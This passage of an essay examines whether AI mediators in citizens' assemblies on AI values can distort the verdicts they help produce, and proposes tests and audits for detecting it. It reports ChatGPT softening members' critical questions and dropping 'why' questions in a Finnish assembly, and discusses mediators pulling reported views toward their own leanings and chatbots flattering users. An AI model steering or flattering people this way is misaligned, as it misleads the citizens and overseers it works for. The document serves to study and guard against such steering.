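Members need to know about the AI to correct its work, but mentioning it in the invitation may change who comes. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch tested this in the German survey experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*. Each of the 1,850 respondents read about six tasks in a deliberation, three done by AI and three by people. When AI did the task, their interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower, and they rated the deliberation's quality 0.29 points lower.

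The effects are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. People particularly disliked having AI summarize content, organize arguments and combine opinions, the jobs researchers consider most promising for it. They had little objection to AI fact-checking, even though models' mistakes are an obvious concern there.

Respondents who saw great benefits in AI were at least as willing to join a deliberation that used AI as one that did not, while those who saw great risks were less willing. An assembly on AI values that openly uses AI could therefore lose some of the people most likely to object to how AI behaves.

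A small difference in willingness to take part can matter, because few people accept such invitations. In Finland, 186 of the 8,000 people invited (2.3 percent) volunteered. Suppose organizers invite 4,000 skeptics and 4,000 others, and 2.5 percent of each group would normally volunteer. If the mention of AI reduces the skeptics' rate to 2 percent, their share of the volunteers falls from 50 to 44 percent. Balancing the assembly by age and education would not reliably correct this, because the difference follows attitudes to AI rather than the usual gaps in political participation.

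The Finnish organizers explained their use of AI at the first meeting, after participants had agreed to come. This timing probably limits AI's effect on recruitment, but people may then discover they have joined something they object to. It would be better to disclose the AI in the invitation, ask volunteers about their attitudes to it, and select members so that the assembly matches the population on those attitudes too. This works only if enough skeptics volunteer, which organizers could encourage by promising groups that work without AI.

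Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience with AI-assisted deliberation might make people more supportive, but most people who are invited won't have had that experience. Disclosure also can't replace the other safeguards, since warnings about a biased writing assistant did not stop it from changing people's opinions.

### Before the first meeting

Organizers can record members' views before the process exposes them to any AI, as deliberative polls do by design. The Finnish organizers asked about energy policy in the recruitment survey and about AI in a second survey, which participants completed before receiving the briefing. This requires one more questionnaire and gives organizers a baseline for detecting later changes.

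By the end, participants' agreement with the statement "I am afraid of AI" had fallen by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They were also more interested in AI's development and felt somewhat more positive about it. There was no comparison group, so working with ChatGPT may not have caused these changes. But if using an AI tool does make people less afraid of AI, an assembly that uses one while judging AI may become more lenient for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

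A baseline survey can't remove the influence of chatbots that members used before taking it. With about 50 members, comparing heavy chatbot users with the others would detect only large differences.

A briefing written by people keeps a model from framing the issue before members discuss it. The Finnish organizers mostly used human-written material from expert bodies, but had ChatGPT condense the government's medium-term climate plan. They asked for 700 to 1,000 words, but the first attempts came to about 300 and covered the plan's themes rather haphazardly. After revising the instructions, the researchers got several versions of about 500 words, picked one and added important details themselves.

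The experts could check this text against its sources, so this was one of the safer uses of AI. But checking individual facts doesn't show whether a different selection of facts would have led members to other conclusions. The assembly did not test this, because everyone received the same briefing.

Keeping AI out of briefings disadvantages people who struggle with official language. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a European project which found that 92 to 96 percent of sentences in documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplification. In one example, a model changed a sentence about "life expectancy at birth" into one about how long babies "were expected to live", and rounded 76.8 years to 77. An expert can easily check such a change. Organizers could therefore have people choose the content and a model simplify it, and show the original next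 to each simplified sentence.

### Human facilitators and AI-written questions

Trained human moderators led the small groups in Finland. They can prevent the steering that may occur when an AI facilitator repeats one member's proposal, although they may steer groups in their own ways. Participants rated their moderators' impartiality at about 9 out of 10 or higher after every meeting, but participants' trust does not reliably show whether they were steered.

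The main drawback of human facilitators is the number needed. The assembly had nine or ten for about 50 people. At that rate, an online process with 5,000 participants would need roughly 900 to 1,000, so this safeguard is practical for an assembly but not for mass deliberation.

The moderators could not prevent ChatGPT from changing what the groups asked the experts. On the first day, it condensed all the groups' questions into nine. On the second day, each group wrote its own questions. On the third day, ChatGPT again wrote nine questions on energy poverty from everyone's suggestions. For the next topic, energy advice, it condensed each group's questions to two, and members could only decide which of the two to ask first.

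| Participants' ratings of the questions (0–10) | Day 1, AI | Day 2, no AI | Day 3, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 7.0 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Useful | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Clear | 8.2 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

Neither method was consistently rated higher. Participants found the AI's first set of questions clearer and more useful than their own, but the third day's questions were the least popular of all. The subjects also differed, and a general question may suit people who are first learning how an energy system works, but not people who want to know why a particular family can't pay for heating.

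The questions that ChatGPT left out are more informative. The organizers noticed that its first set lacked critical questions, such as whether Finland has to belong to the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left. It also dropped questions that began with "why". On the third day, participants complained that the AI's questions were too general and too "nice", and moderators reported that it had written the same questions for almost every group. After the day without AI, by contrast, the experts told the organizers that the participants' questions had put them in a difficult position.

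This is direct evidence from a real assembly that a model can soften criticism, though it is not a controlled comparison. Such softening could seriously weaken a check on AI values. A member might want to ask a company's engineer, "Why did you release it when your own tests showed this problem?" If a model turned this into "How do companies approach safety testing?", the engineer could answer without mentioning the problem. Jäske and colleagues recommend letting members choose or edit AI-written questions, and they suggest using AI to help groups come up with harder ones.

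### Letting participants correct the summaries

Members can correct a summary only if they can see it, but according to People Powered's *Using AI after a participatory process finishes*, many AI tools for making sense of the results are visible only to the organizers.

The Finnish members had more control over their final statement than over the questions. They had proposed 27 facts about the country's energy system, which ChatGPT grouped and condensed to at most ten. Small groups then judged whether these facts were relevant, reliable and understandable, and edited them. A later fact-check found that only one of the chosen facts needed correcting.

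The editing, done on Zoom, took longer than the organizers had planned. Moderators had to type changes, share their screens and lead the discussion at the same time. They gave the facts only 3.6 out of 10 for how finished they were at the end of that day. AI saved time on the first draft, but members needed some of that time to fix it.

Jäske and colleagues recommend that groups discuss the AI's output together instead of only giving individual feedback. Discussion seems especially useful for catching omissions. Someone who never asked about the electricity exchange may not notice that the question is missing, but the person who asked it can bring it up, and others may remember why it mattered. The assembly shows that such corrections are possible, but it doesn't show what share of omissions members catch. In experiments with AI-written political opinions, people edited the text less than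 a quarter of the time.

Errors are much harder to correct in large consultations. Weinberg reports that AI helped Fort Collins, Colorado, analyze more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a disputed land-use issue. California's Engaged California program used AI to organize public input on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. These cases show that governments can now process far more text than their staff could read, but not that the summaries were accurate. Weinberg suggests showing each participant how the AI categorized their comment and letting them report mistakes, which divides the checking among the people best able to do it.

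### Linking each claim to its sources

Links from a summary to the original comments make these checks faster. Zaghouani proposes linking every clause in a draft to the comments that probably influenced it, with an estimate of how certain each link is. Software would look for comments similar in meaning to the clause, then have the model write the clause again without a suspected source. If the clause changes, the comment probably influenced it. The test would need to be repeated several times because a model can word a clause differently even when the comments are the same.

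Such links make it easy to spot claims that nobody made. A reader who follows the link from "members support automatic alerts" and finds only comments about privacy will know that something is wrong. But readers can't use the links to find a comment that the model ignored, because no clause links to it. Zaghouani therefore also wants participants to be able to start from their own comment and see what it influenced, so that they can object if it influenced nothing.

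Participants could challenge three clauses per round, or up to about five if they belonged to a small opinion group. The limits would keep a few people from flooding the process, and small groups would get extra challenges because unusual views are more likely to be left out. No assembly has tried this design, and participants who trust the summary may not follow the links.

### Minority reports and generative social choice

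The final text should preserve some disagreement. The simplest safeguard is a minority report, in which members who reject a recommendation write their own statement. It gives readers a view that the mediator might have softened or left out, and it requires no technology. However, it makes the document longer and the message less united, and a company could use the lack of unity as an excuse to do nothing.

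*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a more systematic way to represent disagreement. A language model produces a set of statements, called a slate, instead of one consensus text. If the slate has k statements for n people, any group of at least n/k people with similar enough views is entitled to one of them.

The method uses the model for two tasks. It writes new statements, and it predicts how each person would rate them based on that person's answers to a survey. It then builds the slate one statement at a time:

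1. Find the statement that n/k of the remaining people would all rate as highly as possible, judged by the lowest rating among them.
2. Add the statement to the slate and set aside the n/k people who like it most.
3. Repeat with everyone who is left until the slate has k statements.

Suppose 12 members are discussing whether chatbots should correct their users, and the slate has room for three statements. Each group of four then has a claim to one. The members would rate the possible statements as follows, from 0 to 6:

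| Statement | Eight members | Four members |
|---|---|---|
| A: Correct every factual mistake | 6 | 1 |
| B: Correct mistakes only if the user asks | 1 | 5 |
| C: Handle mistakes with care | 3 | 3 |

A mediator looking for one text that nobody strongly dislikes would choose C, although nobody likes it much. Generative social choice picks A first, because four people would give it a 6, and sets four of A's supporters aside. It then picks A again, possibly reworded, for the other four supporters. The remaining four people prefer B, so B takes the third place on the slate. The slate shows that two-thirds of the members want firm correction and one-third do not.

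Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure satisfies balanced justified representation. This condition requires a way to match the n participants to the k statements in equal numbers, so that no group of at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their matched statements below it. The other statement can be anything someone could write, not just a statement that someone proposed.

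The guarantee has limits even if the model makes no mistakes. It is met for a group as long as one member is well represented, so other members may not be. With five statements, it covers only groups that make up at least a fifth of the participants, so a concern shared by a tenth of them could be missing. Guaranteeing that smaller group a place would take ten statements.

The proof also assumes that the model predicts every rating correctly and always finds the best statement. Suppose it predicts that the four members would give B a 2, when they would actually give it a 5. C, with a 3, would then take the third place, and the four members would get a vague statement instead of one they would all have liked. The same would happen if the model failed to generate B.

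Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings with 100 Americans who answered questions about abortion. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time. The team then matched 100 other people to the resulting five statements, 20 to each, and showed them their statement. Of these, 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

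This is a strong result for such a divisive subject. Asking new people was also a good test, because the statements had to represent more than the people whose answers the model was given. But Americans have argued about abortion for decades, so the main positions probably appeared many times in the model's training data. Predictions may be less accurate for new questions about AI, and an average error can hide larger errors for people with unusual views. The team had also used the method in an earlier pilot on a question about AI values, namely how far chatbots should adapt to individual users.

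In *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up with a similar title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) point out that the original guarantee fails when predictions are imperfect. They developed a version that weakens gradually as errors grow. Under this version, a group may need to be larger before it has a claim, and its members' ratings must be further below what they could have been. In the example above, if errors doubled the required size, a group would need eight members to be sure of a place, so the four who prefer B would have no claim.

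Organizers can use the new procedure without knowing how large the errors are, but they need an estimate to know how much it guarantees. They can get one by asking some participants for real ratings and comparing these with the predictions. They can also ask everyone to rate the final slate. Low ratings from the four members would show that something had gone wrong, but not that B was the missing statement.

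Boehmer and colleagues also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. In their example, nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would include everyone but suggest an even split. The new method gives nine-tenths of the space to the larger group, so readers can see how common each view is.

Strategic input can also distort AI-written consensus statements, according to Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*.

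### The final vote

A vote lets members reject a text that the AI got wrong. The Finnish members voted on each recommendation separately, using paper forms, and 22 passed. These began as more than 120 suggestions, which ChatGPT had only sorted by theme. Members merged and rewrote them themselves, so the model had less influence on the recommendations than on the facts. Members finally approved the whole statement unanimously by a show of hands. The separate votes are better evidence of what members wanted, because objecting alone in public is harder than leaving a box unticked.

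Members can't vote for an idea that was dropped before the ballot was drawn up. ChatGPT was instructed to condense the 27 proposed facts to no more than ten, from which members then chose eight by vote. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the vote, although some of the 27 overlapped and members edited the shorter list before voting on it. Organizers could put an unedited proposal on the ballot whenever its author asked, or have some members write a competing text without AI. Both would take more time, and a long ballot may tire people and lead them to vote carelessly.

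Deliberative polls largely avoid this problem because their results are participants' answers to survey questions, so nobody has to write a consensus text. But organizers write those questions before the discussion, so the results may leave out a proposal that emerges during it. Polls are therefore safer for judging known options but less useful for discovering what developers have overlooked.

### Published logs and outside audits

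Jäske and colleagues published all the prompts they used, which took little effort and lets critics notice problems such as the request for recurring themes. A complete log would also record the exact model version, the comments it received, every draft it produced and the changes people made. Discarded drafts matter because organizers may generate several texts and keep the one they like. One of the Finnish moderators suggested running the same prompt several times and having a person pick the best and most varied result. This could recover a question that a single run left out, but it would also give that person considerable power over the text.

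With a commercial model, even the organizers can't fully explain the output. The Finnish team gave ChatGPT only selected documents and participants' contributions, but couldn't rule out that it also drew on its training data. A company can also change or withdraw a model, after which nobody can repeat the work. Jäske and colleagues therefore recommend open-source models where possible, since their data and algorithms are more transparent. But organizers would have to run such a model themselves, and that difficulty was one reason the Finnish team used ChatGPT.

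Logs can also expose participants. Someone who describes a violent parent or a mental illness may not want that published, even anonymously. An outside auditor could examine the full record in confidence and publish only the findings. The auditor could compare a random sample of comments with the summaries, look for groups whose views are missing from them, and run the same material through other mediators.

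Weinberg proposes that such audits require a tool to preserve dissenting and uncommon contributions at least about as well as people summarizing without AI, and that organizers not use a tool that fails. This is fairer than demanding perfection, since human note-takers lose things too, but it is expensive because someone has to write the human summaries for comparison. Organizers could limit the cost by testing a tool once on a few hundred comments before the assembly starts, when they can still choose a different one.

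## How to test whether the check can contradict the AI

An audit can show that a mediator loses one comment in ten, but not whether the mediator could keep an assembly from rejecting something an AI system values. That requires testing the assembly's verdict. In the contradiction test, if citizens who deliberated without the AI would reject a value that the AI holds, the AI-assisted process must report the rejection.

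The test is based on disagreement because agreement is weak evidence that the check is independent. Suppose a model favors making chatbots seem as human as possible, and an assembly that used this model as its mediator approves. The citizens may really approve, or the mediator may have written its own view into the result. The agreement is reassuring only if testing has shown that the assembly's process can produce a result that contradicts the model.

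A process that rejected everything would also pass this test, so organizers need some cases in which citizens agree with the AI. They also need more than one issue, because a mediator could report citizens' rejection of one policy and hide their rejection of another.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Let 0 mean that chatbots should never seem human and 1 that they should seem as human as possible. An average below 0.5 counts as a rejection of humanlike chatbots. Citizens who deliberated without AI would end up at 0.3. The mediator's neutral point, the position toward which it pulls all others, is 0.7. In the simple editing formula from Tsirtsis and colleagues, m is the weight that the citizens' own view keeps:

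reported view = m × 0.3 + (1 − m) × 0.7

If m is 0.8, the report is 0.38, which still shows rejection, but weaker than it was. If m is 0.4, the report is 0.54, which wrongly shows that citizens approve of something they reject. The threshold between reporting rejection and reporting approval is m = 0.5, where the report is exactly 0.5.

The threshold depends on how firmly citizens reject the value. For an unaided view x below 0.5 and a neutral point ν above 0.5, the rejection survives only if:

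m > (ν − 0.5) / (ν − x)

With the same neutral point, an unaided view of 0.1 survives if m is above one third, but a view of 0.45 survives only if m is above 0.8. A mediator can therefore pass the test on an issue that most people feel strongly about and fail it on a close one.

The formula also shows why agreement is uninformative. If the citizens' unaided view had been 0.7, the report would be 0.7 whatever m was, even if the mediator ignored the citizens completely.

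Organizers can estimate m by giving the mediator two sets of opinions whose average positions they know. Suppose the averages are 0.2 and 0.8, and the mediator reports 0.30 and 0.78. The inputs are 0.6 apart and the reports are 0.48 apart, so m is 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8, and solving for the neutral point gives 0.7. A real mediator's reports may not change linearly with the inputs, so a serious test would need inputs at several positions, especially near 0.5.

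### Parallel groups with human and AI mediators

The most direct test is to assign citizens to groups at random, give every group the same issue and briefing, and have humans mediate half the groups and an AI mediate the other half. If the human-mediated and AI-mediated groups reach different verdicts, the type of mediator is the likely cause.

In the closest existing study, Alsobay and colleagues had groups choose a host city with a human facilitator, with GPT-4o, or with neither. They found no significant difference in the decisions, but the study could have missed a large one. With 70 groups in each condition, the share choosing the best city could plausibly be anywhere from 22 percentage points lower to about 7 points higher with GPT-4o than with a human. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of two in the number of facts groups shared, not a difference in their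 decisions.

The Habermas Machine experiment compared human and AI mediators inside the same 75 groups. This design efficiently shows which statements people prefer, but it can't show whether the machine leads groups to different verdicts than human mediators do, because every group read statements from both. Tessler and colleagues also paid human mediators a bonus for each statement the group preferred. A contradiction test should pay them for accuracy instead, since an accurate report of a rejection may not please anyone.

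Parisi and colleagues left human mediators out of the charity experiment because they are expensive and differ from one another. Among 316 American facilitators whose prices Alsobay and colleagues looked up, the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. At those rates, hiring a professional for one day for each of seventy groups would cost roughly $105,000 to $210,000. The mediators might also share the AI's leanings, perhaps because they use chatbots themselves, and then the two sets of groups would agree for the wrong reason.

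A third set of groups can help explain any difference. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* compared people who reflected with an AI before a discussion, people who followed written instructions for reflecting and people who did neither. The researchers needed the written instructions to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of stopping to think. A test of AI recaps should likewise include groups that pause and write their own.

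### Mediators with opposed leanings

Organizers can also compare an AI mediator with itself. They give the same opinions to two versions, one with instructions to lean toward humanlike chatbots and one with instructions to lean against them. In the formula, the citizens' view cancels out:

difference between reports = (1 − m) × (ν₁ − ν₂)

Suppose the neutral points of the two versions are 0.8 and 0.2. Then m is 0.8 if the reports differ by 0.12, and 0.4 if they differ by 0.36. An advantage of this design is that it doesn't require knowing what citizens would have concluded without AI.

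Tsirtsis and colleagues ran a version of this test with written posts. As they gave an editing model increasingly conservative instructions, its bias in favor of abortion weakened and then reversed. Jakesch and colleagues also used assistants with opposed leanings in a co-writing experiment, but the participants wrote alone and no group had to reach a verdict.

The main difficulty is finding the neutral points, because a model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how it edits. An instructed leaning may also be cruder than one acquired in training, so members might notice and resist it. And the design can't detect faults that both versions share. If neither version mentions the people whom users discuss with a chatbot, the two reports will match despite the omission.

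Secretly giving a real assembly a slanted mediator would be wrong, because the assembly's verdict may affect other people. Organizers could instead run the test with recorded opinions, or with volunteers who have agreed to take part in an experiment.

### Known dissent in the input

Another approach is to add objections to the input and check whether they appear in the output. Zhu and colleagues came close to this when they identified minority opinions separately and found that summaries represented them less well.

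There was less than 10 percent overlap between the people who called their own views unusual and those whose texts the researchers' software picked out as unusual. People who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly, for example that they weren't sure what tariffs would do. The software found confident but rare arguments, such as that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. A test should therefore include both kinds of dissent, because a mediator that passes on a blunt, familiar objection to humanlike chatbots might still lose a widow's uncertain remark that her chatbot has started to sound like her husband.

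Tessler and colleagues tested whether criticism affected the Habermas Machine's statements. In 50 groups, members wrote critiques and then ranked revised statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. They ranked that version's statements higher. The critiques had some influence, but the result doesn't show that a critique rejecting an entire proposal would be reflected in the revised statement.

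Gudiño-Rosero checked whether the Habermas Machine's group statements matched the majority position among the opinions. Software labeled each opinion and statement as agreeing with a proposal, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. About 56 percent of the machine's statements did not match the majority position, and the figures for three other models were between 56 and 63 percent.

A mismatch does not necessarily mean that the statement reversed the majority's view. If three of five members oppose a proposal and the statement fairly describes both sides, the software may label the statement ambiguous, which counts as a mismatch. When no position had a majority, the method usually labeled the group itself ambiguous, so a statement that leaned either way also counted as a mismatch. The software was 98 percent accurate on individual opinions, but it may not be as accurate on group statements, which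 are a different kind of text. The contradiction test should measure the share of majority rejections that became approvals in the group statement. It should separately count rejections that became ambiguous, because a company could treat an ambiguous statement as permission.

An objection can also remain in the text without affecting the verdict. Similarly, the extra facts that GPT-4o drew out in the host-city study did not improve groups' decisions.

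Invented objections may be clearer than real ones, and an actor who voices them in an assembly deceives the other members. A better test would be to have members write down their own objections before the AI does anything, keep a sealed copy, and compare it with the final report.

### Issues on which the public and the model differ

Organizers can make a contradiction more likely by choosing issues on which they already know people and models disagree. The public principles that differed from Anthropic's are one source of such issues.

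*DOCKET* (2026) compares public comments written by AI and by people on regulations proposed by US federal agencies. Sixty percent of the claims in the AI's comments were about procedure, compared with 16 percent in people's comments. Only 0.8 percent of the AI's claims were based on personal experience. *DOCKET* warns that a summarizing tool with the same tendency would tell an agency only what a typical lawyer would have said. This is a prediction, because the figures describe comments that models wrote, not summaries of people's comments. An organizer could test it by giving an AI mediator many comments based on personal experience and counting how many of those experiences remain in its summary.

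This design works only for differences that somebody has already noticed, and developers may have corrected these. Evidence of what the public thinks also tends to come from surveys, and people might have changed their minds in a good discussion. So if an AI-assisted assembly sided with the AI, organizers could not tell whether good reasons had persuaded its members or the AI had steered them, unless other groups had deliberated on the same issue without AI.

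### DeliberationBench

Past deliberative polls already contain such groups. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt et al.) uses the opinion changes in these polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people.

They took results from four American polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had conducted:

| Poll | Participants | Subjects used |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 523 | Taxes and benefits |
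| 2021 | 962 | Climate and energy |
| 2022 | 582 | Voting rules |
| 2023 | 393 | Chatbots |

Hewitt and colleagues chose 65 proposals from these polls, on 12 topics, half of which concerned chatbots. They left out subjects such as immigration, where the facts had changed too much since the last poll. The chatbot proposals covered questions such as whether a chatbot should use past conversations without telling the user, and whether it should limit itself to friendship and avoid romance.

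The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants were to discuss their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after.

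About 44 percent of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the proposals about chatbots. Proposals of both kinds that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations. The travel group showed no such relationship, so merely using a chatbot doesn't explain it. The six models had very similar effects.

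The conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together as deliberation had. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, although the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed in the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear, but did not test this explanation.

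The results are fairly good news about the direction of chatbots' influence. But a positive relationship across 65 proposals doesn't rule out contradictions on individual ones, and those contradictions matter most to a check on AI values. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time, especially any that would benefit the company behind the model. For example, it would be worrying if deliberation turned people against the undisclosed use of past conversations while talking to a chatbot made them like it more.

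The agreement may also arise because the models learned from the polls' published results, or from the same expert arguments that went into the briefings. A chatbot could also influence people more effectively than a poll did, which is one reason Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the benchmark.

The standard becomes much harder to use once the polls are AI-assisted. Suppose that deliberating without AI lowers support for humanlike chatbots by 0.5 points, while talking to a chatbot raises it by 0.4. The benchmark shows that the chatbot moves opinion in the opposite direction from deliberation. If the next poll uses an AI mediator that pushes support up by 0.7 points, the poll will show a rise of 0.2. The chatbot will then seem to agree with the deliberating public, and its score will improve even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

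Pollsters could prevent this by having some groups in every poll deliberate without AI and publishing their results separately. The old polls also remain useful as long as the facts behind a proposal haven't changed. Stanford's automated moderator is less of a risk than a mediator that writes recaps, since it never summarizes or rephrases. But even a poll without AI would draw participants from a public that uses chatbots.

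### What counts as the unaided view

Citizens' unaided view can mean what they would conclude if the process used no AI, or what they would think if AI had never influenced them. Researchers can estimate the first by running parallel groups without AI, but no experiment can fully recover the second, because even people who avoid chatbots read articles and talk to colleagues that chatbots have influenced.

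Organizers can still get some evidence about the second. They could compare members who use chatbots with members who don't, but these groups probably also differ in age, work and attitudes to technology. It would be better to ask a random half of the volunteers to stop using chatbots for two months before the assembly. If the two halves reached similar verdicts, recent use probably made little difference. But two months may be too short. The effects of single persuasive conversations mostly wore off within five to ten months, and habits formed over years of use may last much longer.

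If a process passes every test in which its members deliberate without AI, it does not hide the objections they bring with them. It can still miss a fault that everyone has grown used to.

Citizens who deliberate without AI do not necessarily judge better, because they might misread a technical report that a model would have explained correctly. One way to tell whether the AI helped or steered the groups that used it is to have the aided and unaided groups read each other's reasons and vote again. If the unaided groups change their verdict once they understand the report, the AI probably helped. If they understand it and still disagree, steering becomes more likely.

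### How many people a test needs

Detecting small shifts requires many participants. If everyone answered independently, organizers would need about 1,600 people with the AI and 1,600 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in support from 50 to 55 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. A 10-point shift would take about 400 people in each condition, and a 2-point shift about 10,000.

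People who deliberate together don't answer independently, so the test needs more of them. In groups of five, if the correlation between members' answers is 0.2, it needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many people. Detecting the 5-point shift would then take about 2,900 people, or 580 groups, in each condition. Alsobay and colleagues had 70 groups. Comparing one assembly of 150 people with another would be nearly useless, because support in the two could easily differ by 11 points by chance even if all the members answered independently.

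It is cheaper to observe each group both with and without AI. For this design, Parisi and colleagues calculate the number of groups G from the effect size d, which is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts across groups. With the same standards as above:

G ≈ 7.8 / d²

If the average shift is 5 points and the standard deviation is 25, the standardized effect (d) is 0.2 and the test needs about 200 groups. Halving the shift would quadruple that number. A group can't approach the same question afresh twice, so each group needs different questions with and without AI, assigned at random. Parisi and colleagues planned their larger study to detect an effect of 0.19, but on changes in agreement rather than on steering, such as the 5.5-point charity shift.

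Organizers could begin by running the same few hundred recorded comments through a mediator many times. This requires no new participants and can reveal slanted reports. It can't show whether the reports would change anyone's mind.

A finding of no shift passes the test only if the study could have detected a shift large enough to matter. This condition applies, for example, to Argyle and colleagues' finding that an AI assistant left policy positions unchanged in chats about gun laws. Organizers should decide in advance on the largest shift they would accept, and require the plausible range for the actual shift to exclude anything larger. The limit should be stricter for close verdicts, which a small shift can reverse.

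### Who would have to act on a contradiction

If groups with an AI mediator reach a different verdict from groups without one, the organizers have to act, for example by withdrawing the mediator and repeating the affected sessions. If the assembly's verdict contradicts the AI's values, the company that built the AI has to change the system or explain why it won't.

Tsirtsis and colleagues examined European Union rules and found it unclear whether companies must test their models for nudging people's texts in one direction, or prevent it. The AI Act requires companies to document how they train and test general-purpose models. Companies with the largest models must also assess systemic risks, but slanted editing probably doesn't count as one. Stricter rules apply to AI intended to influence votes, but a company could reply that its mediator is only meant to report opinions. The Digital Services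 Act requires platforms to examine their effects on civic discourse only if they have at least 45 million monthly users, far more than any citizens' assembly has.

Developers could do some of the testing. Tessler and colleagues (2026) call for tools that continuously verify that a mediator is fair. Continuous checks matter because a company can update a model between the test and the assembly. But a developer that checks its own mediator has an interest in passing it, so someone else should be able to repeat the checks.

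Organizers could specify in a contract who runs the test, how large a shift counts as failure and what happens to the verdict if the mediator fails. The company could promise to respond publicly to every rejected value within, say, three months. Without such terms, the company could blame a contradiction on biased human mediators, and its critics could blame it on the AI. Both sides will accept the terms more easily before the test, when neither knows whom the result will favor.
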